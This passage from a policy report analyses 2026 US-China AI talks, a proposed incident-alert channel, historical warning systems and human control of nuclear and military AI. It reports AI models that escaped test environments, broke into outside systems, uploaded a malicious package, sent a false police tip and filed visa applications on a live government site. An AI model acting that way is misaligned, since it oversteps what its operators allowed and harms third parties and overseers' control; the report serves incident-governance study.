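It is unclear whether officials held the November session separately, who attended if they did, and what it produced. On November 17, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. It also noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

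The session may have taken place within the summit. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen, and in November that the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue. According to Phoenix TV, the US planned to make superintelligence a focus of its consultations with China during the APEC gathering. If those consultations were the session, both governments kept to the September timetable. But a conversation among leaders and their closest advisers is poorly suited to comparing methods of testing models, the most practical item on Bessent's list. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

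The work of the new Board of Trade is easier to verify than that of the AI dialogue. The presidents chartered the board in May and put it into operation in September. China's commerce ministry then announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon. The only session of the AI dialogue that both governments have clearly described is the one on September 20.

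### Preparations for Miami

The next opportunity is the mid-December G20 summit in Miami, at Trump's golf club in Doral. The two governments agreed in September to support each other as hosts of the APEC and G20 summits, and the Chinese text adds that both presidents intended to attend.

Plans for discussing AI there are much less clear. The G20 seems unlikely to agree on rules, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reported. Trump and Xi could still announce something between themselves, such as which offices will run each end of the incident channel or a date for the next session of the dialogue. Either would be a small step that outsiders could verify.

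The current tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027, less than a month after the summit. The same American officials handle both trade and AI, so a difficult negotiation over the truce could leave them little time for AI. It could also make an AI agreement more likely, if the two presidents wanted something to announce and found AI easier to agree on than tariffs.

George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects them to look for easy results elsewhere. He told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that starting with something easy could "build more mutual trust". Chips are certainly a hard subject, but the incident channel may be easier because both governments have already accepted it in principle.

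### How analysts judge the summits

American and Chinese analysts differed over the Beijing summit, partly because they were looking for different things. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the meeting had resulted in few major new deals. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Both assessments can be right, because in May the two governments agreed only to talk about AI, and the value of that agreement depended on what officials did with it.

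The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, offered a third reading in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). It argued that Xi's new framework of strategic stability appeared designed to extend the trade truce and give China more time. Chinese leaders faced economic trouble at home and wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. If that is correct, China has a reason to keep the AI dialogue going even if it achieves nothing on AI, because the talks help keep the wider relationship calm. Continued talks would then be weak evidence that either government was taking the risks of AI more seriously.

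Reactions to the Washington visit were similarly divided. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese statement as light on details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would not depend only on the two presidents.

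The Geneva dialogue failed partly because it lacked such institutions, which supports Wang's argument. So far, however, the argument describes trade better than AI. The Board of Trade has met without the presidents and has a working group below it. The AI dialogue has had one confirmed session, held days before a summit, and its next one was to coincide with another summit. If AI officials met in a month without a summit, that would be better evidence for Wang's view than any further statement by the leaders.

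The table below lists the outcomes of 2026, using the levels of commitment from the first section. The last column gives "statement only" where officials or leaders have expressed only an aim or a principle.

| Date | Outcome | Written source | Confirmed by both sides? | Level of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14–15 | Agreement to launch an AI dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry briefing, May 19; absent from the American fact sheet | Yes, on the American side at first only in interviews | Exchange of views |
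| May | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | None; Bessent's CNBC interview | Absent from the Chinese announcement | Statement only |
| September 20 | First session, during trade talks | Chinese commerce ministry briefing, September 24 | Yes; Bessent described it on CNBC | Exchange of views |
| September 25–26 | Dialogue on risks and benefits, with a further meeting | Both official texts | Yes, with different names and dates | Exchange of views |
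| September 25–26 | Incident channel | Both official texts | Yes | Notification, with terms still to settle |
| November 10 | Exchange of best practices on testing and human judgment | Treasury text of Bessent's speech | An American expectation | Exchange of views, if it takes place |
| November 19 | "Joint guardrails" | None; Trump's remarks | The Chinese account uses a different phrase | Statement only |
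| November 19 | AI "always under human control" | Chinese account of the meeting | Close to Bessent's wording of November 10, but no joint text | Statement only |
| November 19 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | None; Bessent's CNBC interview, November 20 | Not in writing | Statement only |

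## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

The United States proposed the incident channel that both governments accepted in September 2026. After the New York talks on September 20, Bessent told reporters that it would be a "notification mechanism" for any situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI", according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers and presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty.

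Bessent has since described the channel differently. According to Newsroom America's summary of his November speech, it would be for prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models. The two descriptions cover different events. If criminals used a downloaded model to shut down a power grid, the incident would reach "a national security level", but it's unclear which country would have to send the alert. If a company's model escaped from a test environment and did little damage, the incident would involve that country's model without threatening anyone's security. No public text settles which description is right, how soon a "prompt" alert must be sent, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

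The best argument for a channel is that one side could mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche makes this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, and adds that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a shared understanding of how to respond. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called it remarkable that official talks had lapsed for over two years, citing the growing number of incidents with frontier models.

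American companies' models broke into outside systems several times in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models did so during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported. OpenAI said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics, EconoTimes reported.

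None of these cases is known to have involved a Chinese government system. If one had, Chinese security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers, with no obvious sign that nobody had ordered it.

### From the company to the other government

Governments can't warn each other about an incident until somebody notices it, and companies do not always notice quickly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If the model had interfered with a Chinese system instead, and detection had taken as long, a channel between the governments would have gone unused for about two months.

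Detection is harder still when a model's weights are public. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer may never learn what the copy has done. This affects China more than the United States, because several leading Chinese companies release their weights. A Chinese promise to report incidents involving "its models" would therefore cover events that neither the government nor the developer can see.

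For the channel to work, a company that knows of an incident has to tell its government. No American federal law clearly requires this for incidents like those of 2026, but the White House has come close to demanding it. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The department processed none of them. The case prompted the first action of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), which said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

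That demand is not a law. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles 2026). The detailed federal guidance on incidents, which three agencies published in October, is voluntary.

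Some US states go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. But California's definition mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a higher risk of catastrophe, so an intrusion that hurt nobody might not qualify. The reports also go to state authorities, which have no part in the dialogue with China. Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set a much shorter deadline, giving most network operators four hours to report a serious case. But those rules were written to deal with damage to networks and data, and they do not easily cover a model that misbehaves on somebody else's system.

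Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose incidents. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use all of this against the company. The task force has since urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That may reduce the risk from regulators, but it would not stop private lawsuits.

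The government then has to decide whether to warn its rival. On the American side, it is unclear who would make that decision. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process for laboratories to report incidents to the government. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, negotiated the channel to China. No public document explains how a report would get from Michael's process to Bessent's channel.

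Whoever decides whether to send a warning will worry about revealing too much. Most of the 2026 intrusions happened during training or testing, so an honest warning could reveal to the other government what an unreleased model can do and which safeguards failed to stop it. It might also reveal a security hole that the company hasn't fixed. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even those, EconoTimes reported.

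A short first message could address most of that concern. It would need to give the time of the incident, the systems affected and a contact, state that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and say whether it was still going on. The recipient needs those facts to protect itself. The sender could leave out how the model works, since the recipient doesn't need to know that.

The harder problem is getting the recipient to believe that an incident was an accident, which experts in the unofficial talks on military AI also ran into. A government caught hacking would have good reason to blame a runaway model, and the US and China already accuse each other of state-backed hacking. Under the federal guidance, according to Hoefer, developers are asked to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root cause. An extract from such logs could support the claim of an accident,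 but only if the company and its government agreed to hand it over.

The same records would be useful afterwards. The guidance asks developers to prepare an after-action report and to strengthen their controls before a system resumes work. A government that received an alert would presumably want to know whether the developer had done both, but nothing published so far entitles it to that information.

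Stanciuc, citing Nikkei, also reported that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Companies could probably do that faster than governments, and their engineers would understand each other better. But the companies are competitors, and each would need its government's permission to discuss weaknesses with a foreign rival.

### What older warning systems required

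Governments have built similar channels for nuclear crises, nuclear accidents, epidemics and military incidents. The table compares the rules of those channels with what is publicly known about the AI channel.

| Arrangement | What triggers a message | Duty to send one? | Time limit | Duty to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline (1963) | An emergency, as either government judges it | No | None | No, but each government must deliver messages to its leader promptly |
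| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | Yes | "Forthwith" | The sender must respond promptly to requests for more information |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | "Yes" to two of four questions, or a case of one of a few listed diseases | Yes | 24 hours after assessing the event | A country must reply within 24 hours when the World Health Organization asks about an event |
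| US–China defence telephone link (2008) | A request for a call by either side | No | None | Not in practice |
| US–China AI channel (2026) | An "incident", without a definition | No public text contains one | "Promptly", according to Bessent | No public text contains one |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Washington–Moscow hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. They used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could write carefully in its own language and the other could translate without rushing. The hotline's most relevant use came during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. An AI channel would similarly let one side explain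 an alarming event before the other reaches the wrong conclusion.

The 1963 memorandum did not oblige Johnson to send that message. A separate agreement in 1971 did require notification, but only of unexplained nuclear incidents that could lead to war. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their nuclear notification links to cyber incidents. Links meant for reporting accidents can also be used to make accusations. In 2016 President Barack Obama's administration used this arrangement to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

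The nuclear accident convention was a response to Chernobyl. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the reactor exploded in April 1986, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. States adopted the convention five months later, and both the United States and China joined it. It requires a government to report the nature, time and exact location of an accident at once, and to add technical details later. But this works only if the government is willing to admit that an accident happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive isotope, ruthenium-106, and no state reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source.

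The health regulations have the most useful trigger, because it is a procedure rather than a description. Officials ask whether an outbreak has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough to require notification.

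Compliance has varied. In April 2009, the United States reported the first Californian cases of a new influenza strain within days of identifying them. At the end of 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on the local health commission's website. According to the WHO's timeline, it asked Chinese officials for information on January 1, 2020 and received some on January 3, after the 24 hours the regulations allow for a first reply.

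The defence telephone link between the United States and China is the closest political precedent and the least encouraging one. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but the Chinese government treated taking the call as a favour and refused it out of anger.

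An AI channel that depended on ministers would be open to the same treatment, and it would be needed most when relations were worst. A safer channel would have duty officers at each end who must acknowledge every message, whatever their ministers decide to do next. The two armed forces' planned memorandum on crisis communication won't be enough by itself, since an accident at a private company may not look like a military matter to either side.

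The nuclear and health rules also have outside support that a bilateral AI channel would lack. Radiation and disease often reveal an incident that a government has not reported, and an international body can then ask it questions. An AI intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers, but the victim may not find them or know which model was responsible. Nobody outside a laboratory will see a dangerous event that stays inside it. The channel is therefore most likely to work for intrusions into the other country's systems, where the sender has to assume the other side will find out anyway.

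### Which incidents should count?

*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in 2024 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people, critical infrastructure, human rights, property or the environment. China is not an OECD member, and the definition is far too broad for an emergency line between the US and Chinese governments, since it would include harm from a faulty hiring program.

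The American guidance of October 2026 is narrower and starts from the model's behaviour instead of the harm. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. This counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

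This definition would suit engineers who want to learn from failures, but not a bilateral channel. Many control incidents would not interest the other government, while an attack by criminals who had hijacked a model might be urgent. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, which neither government is likely to disclose to a rival.

The health test could be adapted to fill the gap. The version below is only an illustration, which neither government has proposed. The last question in the health regulations is how other governments will react to an outbreak, so the equivalent here is whether another government might treat the event as an attack. The first case is an OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian Medicare service. The second is a hypothetical intrusion by the same model into a similar statistics service run by a Chinese ministry.

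| Adapted question | Australian service (real) | Chinese ministry (imagined) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm to safety, security or essential services serious? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Was the model's behaviour unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of effects in another country? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk that another government will see an attack? | Probably not | Yes |
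| Number of "yes" answers | Two | Three |

The answer on harm is "probably not" because OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Under the health regulations' threshold of two "yes" answers, the American government would have to report both cases. With a threshold of three, it would have to report only the Chinese case. If serious harm were a condition, as Bessent's phrase about national security seems to imply, it would report neither.

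The wording of the third question matters as much as the number. If "another country" means the other country in the channel, the Australian case would get only one "yes" and China would not be told. That seems right, because Australia was the country that needed the warning. The answer to the second question may also change over time. A model breaking out of a test was unexpected in June, but after several companies had disclosed similar cases, officials could reasonably say that it no longer was. If reporting depended heavily on surprise, governments would report fewer incidents as incidents became more common.

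Claude Mythos 5's malicious package is harder to judge. People in any country can download software from a public repository, so the risk to other countries is clear from the start, but the amount of harm depends on who installs the package. If officials waited to find out, their warning would come too late to be useful. The nuclear convention deals with this by covering releases that "may" cross a border, and the AI channel would need similar wording.

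The two governments would most easily accept a threshold based mainly on harm, because they would rarely have to use it. But it would miss the imagined Chinese case, where the damage is small and the danger is misunderstanding. Since preventing misunderstanding is one of the reasons Bessent gives for the dialogue, an intrusion that nobody ordered into the other country's government systems should probably trigger a notice by itself, as a single case of smallpox does under the health regulations.

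### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery that fits none of these definitions well. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they told the US government first. They named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public.

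Bessent's September wording fits this case well, because a discovery that weakens widely used encryption is plainly a situation arising from AI that reaches the level of national security. His November wording, "serious incident involving a model", fits poorly because the models worked as intended. Nor was this a control incident, since nothing in the announcement suggests that a model did something its operators hadn't asked for. The adapted health test would probably produce at least three "yes" answers, as the possible harm is serious, the discovery is unusual and people in many countries rely on the same cryptography.

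A good argument against telling China more than the public knows is that its intelligence agencies could use the details to try to read other countries' traffic before those countries had changed their encryption. American agencies now have the same opportunity, and Chinese officials will know that. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). But Britain is a close intelligence ally, so that briefing is weak evidence of what Washington would share with a rival.

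The channel would therefore cover the discovery under the September wording but not under the November wording. If the two governments want to include such cases, they would do better to write a separate rule for them, because a warning about a vulnerability can help an attacker, unlike most warnings about accidents. The rule could still allow a limited notice. Telling Chinese officials a few hours early that an announcement was coming, and that no attack was under way, would have revealed only what they could read in the companies' statement the same day.

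## What could be agreed on nuclear weapons and military AI?

The incident channel is meant for accidents that have already happened, but on nuclear weapons the two governments have tried to rule out one danger in advance. Their 2024 Lima statement, which both published, covers only the decision to use those weapons. The understanding on military operations that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting seems much wider, but the evidence for it is his own account.

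### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should carefully consider the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The first Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but not the one on military AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both and lists them among the meeting's "common understandings". The English wording on nuclear weapons is almost identical in all three texts,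 which is unusual for these two governments.

The presidents made the statement without signing a treaty or joint text, and no published account defines "human control" or describes how either country could check on the other. Jake Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He told reporters that neither country was about to give AI control of its weapons, but that the principle was "a good place to start", as quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

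The Chinese government had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, so its agreement was worth something even if the principle was easy to accept. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the principle was very easy to accept, because an American leader who proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to delegate big decisions. If so, Biden and Xi gave up an option that neither wanted.

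Neither government has withdrawn the statement, but both have since left some doubt about their positions. Saalman (2026) points out in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the Trump administration published no review of nuclear policy in 2025. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman, who writes for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sees this as a return to vaguer language. But the white paper is weak evidence of a retreat, because the Chinese government had used the same general formula since 2021 and nuclear weapons are surely "relevant".

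### How AI could shape a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is everything that connects a country's leaders to its nuclear weapons, including buildings, equipment, communications, procedures and people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons in the United States, while in China that authority rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. In a nuclear campaign, the commission's orders are expected to go directly to the launch units, according to a study Saalman cites.

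A leader can make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and still depend on AI for everything that leads up to it. Suppose software reads a satellite signal as an incoming missile, estimates that the warhead is nuclear and ranks the possible responses. The president has only a few minutes and orders the top-ranked option. This would still satisfy the Lima statement, which requires a human to make the decision.

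The table below follows such a decision through the system and compares the Lima statement with the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The examples are illustrative and do not describe either country's system.

| Stage | What AI could do | What could go wrong | Does the Lima wording cover it? | Does the 2022 American policy cover it? |
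|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combine radar and satellite data to detect a launch | A false alarm | No | Yes, if critical |
| Analysis | Estimate the type of missile and its target | The software mistakes a conventional missile for a nuclear one | No | Yes, if critical |
| Planning | Prepare and rank possible responses | Officials in a hurry accept the first option | No | Yes, if critical |
| Decision | Summarise advice for the leader | The leader has no time to question the summary | Yes, a human must decide | Yes |
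| Message handling | Sort, check and route orders | An order arrives late or altered | Not clearly | Yes, if critical |
| Maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | A weapon is less reliable than its owner believes | No | Probably not |

The warning stage is the most worrying, because AI learns from examples and there are few real nuclear attacks to learn from. A system that does well in simulations could fail in a real crisis, as Mennesson and Harjani explain in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. An enemy might also tamper with the training data, perhaps to make the system ignore certain threats. People under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation too much because it looks objective.

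Both countries have reasons to use AI at these stages anyway. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", Saalman reports. In China, the air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the paths of hypersonic missiles. The Jamestown Foundation argues that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before being hit, and that this gives it a stronger reason to have AI process the data quickly.

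Chinese researchers disagree about whether military AI would make war more likely. A 2018 report from Tsinghua CISS suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they do not trust each other. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies warned in 2025 that AI in nuclear command would increase the risk of escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Both could be right, since AI might reduce false alarms but leave people less able to recognise those that remain.

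### What Bessent described after Shenzhen

Bessent described the scope of the understanding in two different ways in his CNBC interview on November 20, which Lawder and Chiacu reported. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

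If Bessent meant "any" decision literally, the understanding would affect weapons that both navies already have, such as ship-defence guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly. The presidents probably did not mean to give those up. The version limited to "major" operations is more plausible, but Bessent did not define the word. An invasion is clearly major, but it is less clear whether a strike on one warship or a cyberattack on a power grid would count, although either could start a war.

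"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or only watches and can stop the weapon. On the loosest reading, an officer who sends out a hundred drones in the morning has been involved, even if software picks every target that afternoon. "Launched" adds to the problem because it refers only to the start of an operation.

The Lima statement is clearer in almost every respect. It covers one kind of weapon and one decision, and it calls for human "control", which is more than involvement. Both governments published it, whereas no written statement from Shenzhen contains what Bessent described. China's phrase from the meeting, that AI should stay "always under human control", is compatible with his account but does not mention military operations. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of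 Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Bessent may have had a reason to avoid the word "control". The American policy standard for conventional weapons is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A State Department advisory board warned in 2023 that "human control" implied supervising a weapon until it hit its target, and that many guided weapons are not supervised this way. According to Saalman, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the American policy, similarly objects to talk of a human in the "loop" because he considers constant oversight from launch to impact nearly impossible.

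The Chinese government, by contrast, asks for "human control" of weapons in general. A joint text on conventional weapons would therefore have to settle whether a missile that steers itself after launch is under human control. The word "involved" avoids that argument only by leaving open what the person has to do.

A nuclear strike would be a major operation by any definition. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump has therefore accepted at least part of the principle Biden accepted in Lima. The two governments could make this much firmer by republishing the Lima sentence in Miami. That would require very little of them, and it would show that the promise still held after a change of president.

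### Beyond the final decision

Some people would prefer a complete ban on AI in nuclear command. Sun considers that unrealistic and thinks both countries should also consider the possible benefits. Cotton's plans support this view, although he insisted that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. RSIS (2025) argues that, given the state of relations, it is unrealistic to assume the two countries would agree even to limit AI in these systems.

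Sun instead proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, looking for the risks at each one and then agreeing on red lines. Sun does not propose specific lines, but the stages in the table suggest some. The two countries could agree that AI must never send a launch order by itself, and that nobody may act on an AI warning until a separate sensor running different software has confirmed it. The 2022 American policy already goes some way towards this, because it covers both the information that reaches the president and the execution of the order. Asking China to adopt similar wording would be a natural next step if the Trump administration still stands by the policy.

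The experts who met in Thailand used imaginary countries to discuss military accidents, and officials could discuss nuclear decisions the same way. Each side could explain what would worry it without describing its own system. But Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks and would rather have scholars and retired officers prepare for them first. This is slow, but more realistic than expecting two trade negotiators to do the work between rounds of tariff talks.

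Sun also wants to extend the principle of human control to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", which would be defined in unofficial talks. Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as China's DF-26, would be an obvious first candidate. American policy is to keep nuclear weapons under human control and conventional ones under human judgement, but an opponent cannot tell which warhead such a missile is carrying in flight.

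Such an extension would still leave unaddressed one of the main fears in both countries, that AI will help the other side find hidden nuclear forces. The 2018 Tsinghua report noted Chinese and Russian concern that the United States could track mobile missile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, raised a similar concern about American submarines. A country that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early, and a rule about who gives the order would not remove that reason. Limits on surveillance would address this fear more directly, but they would be far harder to negotiate because the same satellites and sensors have many other uses.

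### Other nuclear powers and international declarations

Sun also proposes persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, then taking it to the United Nations. Britain and France should be the easiest to convince because they made a similar promise with the United States in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia would be a more important addition.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The three Western governments objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI in these systems, and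 RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first.

These votes are consistent with the Lima statement, which concerns one decision, while the resolution covers the whole command system. But they suggest that both governments want to remain free to use AI in the rest of that system.

The two countries have an uneven record on wider declarations about military AI. The table includes the US-led political declaration of 2023 and the three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

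| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Endorsed | Probably endorsed |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Led it | Did not endorse |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in the military domain | Voted against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
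| December 2025 | UN Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command systems | Voted against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Sources disagree about whether China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. Saalman says it did not, but RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) and Courthouse News say it did. They are probably right, because Courthouse News reported from The Hague as the summit ended.

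The American position has changed more. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration calling for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command, which sixty countries have endorsed. It also voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later it voted against a similar one, arguing that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

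Eighty-five countries attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries that endorsed it. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe for the hesitation to endorse, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The declaration omitted a proposal from the summits' expert commission for a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions.

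China's behaviour in 2024 suggests that the forum matters to it at least as much as the principle. China did not endorse the Seoul text, which stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi accepted almost the same principle in a private meeting with Biden. The Seoul text covered many other subjects, so China may have objected to one of those instead. However, the Trump administration also dislikes global rules on AI, so the two governments are more likely to agree with each other first than to join a wider declaration. Sun's plan to take the principle to the United Nations would face American opposition even if China supported it.

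### A promise that nobody can check

The most serious objection to these promises is that neither country can tell whether the other is keeping them. Nuclear command systems are among a government's most secret systems, and neither government would let a rival inspect them. Even if one did, its engineers could change the software the next day. From the outside, an order that a general considered for ten minutes looks the same as one that a general approved without reading. Technical checks may help with some AI systems, but nuclear command networks are probably where both governments would be least willing to allow them.

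The usual reply is that a promise can still influence doctrine and training. A commander who knows that a person must approve a launch will buy equipment that allows time for approval and train officers to question what the screen shows. Some American evidence supports this. In 2025, after a new president had taken office, Cotton repeated the 2022 promise about a human in the loop almost word for word, so the command responsible for the weapons had evidently kept at least the language of the promise.

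But that was an American policy, published two years before Lima, so it does not show that an agreement with China changed anything. There is even less evidence from China. Its 2025 white paper did not repeat the nuclear wording, and Saalman finds China's definition of human control unclear. Chinese officers may well train under strict rules on AI, but outsiders have no good way to know.

The votes at the United Nations also support the reply. Mennesson and Harjani argue that the nuclear powers opposed a non-binding resolution partly because even non-binding texts can create expectations about how they should behave. Governments would have less reason to oppose a text that had no effect. This evidence is only suggestive, since a nuclear power loses very little by voting against a resolution.

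The Lima statement is credible even without inspections, because no leader wants to give up the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In warning and planning, where AI offers speed, both armed forces have a motive to rely on it more than they admit. A promise about those stages would be more useful than the Lima statement, but harder to trust without verification.

The United States and China could each publish a national policy that affirms human control, as Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-armed states to do, without adopting the resolution itself. The United States could restate its 2022 policy, and China could explain which stages of a nuclear decision its rule covers. This would help a little, because other countries could compare the two policies and notice if either government later weakened its own.

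## What could be shared on testing models and preventing misuse?

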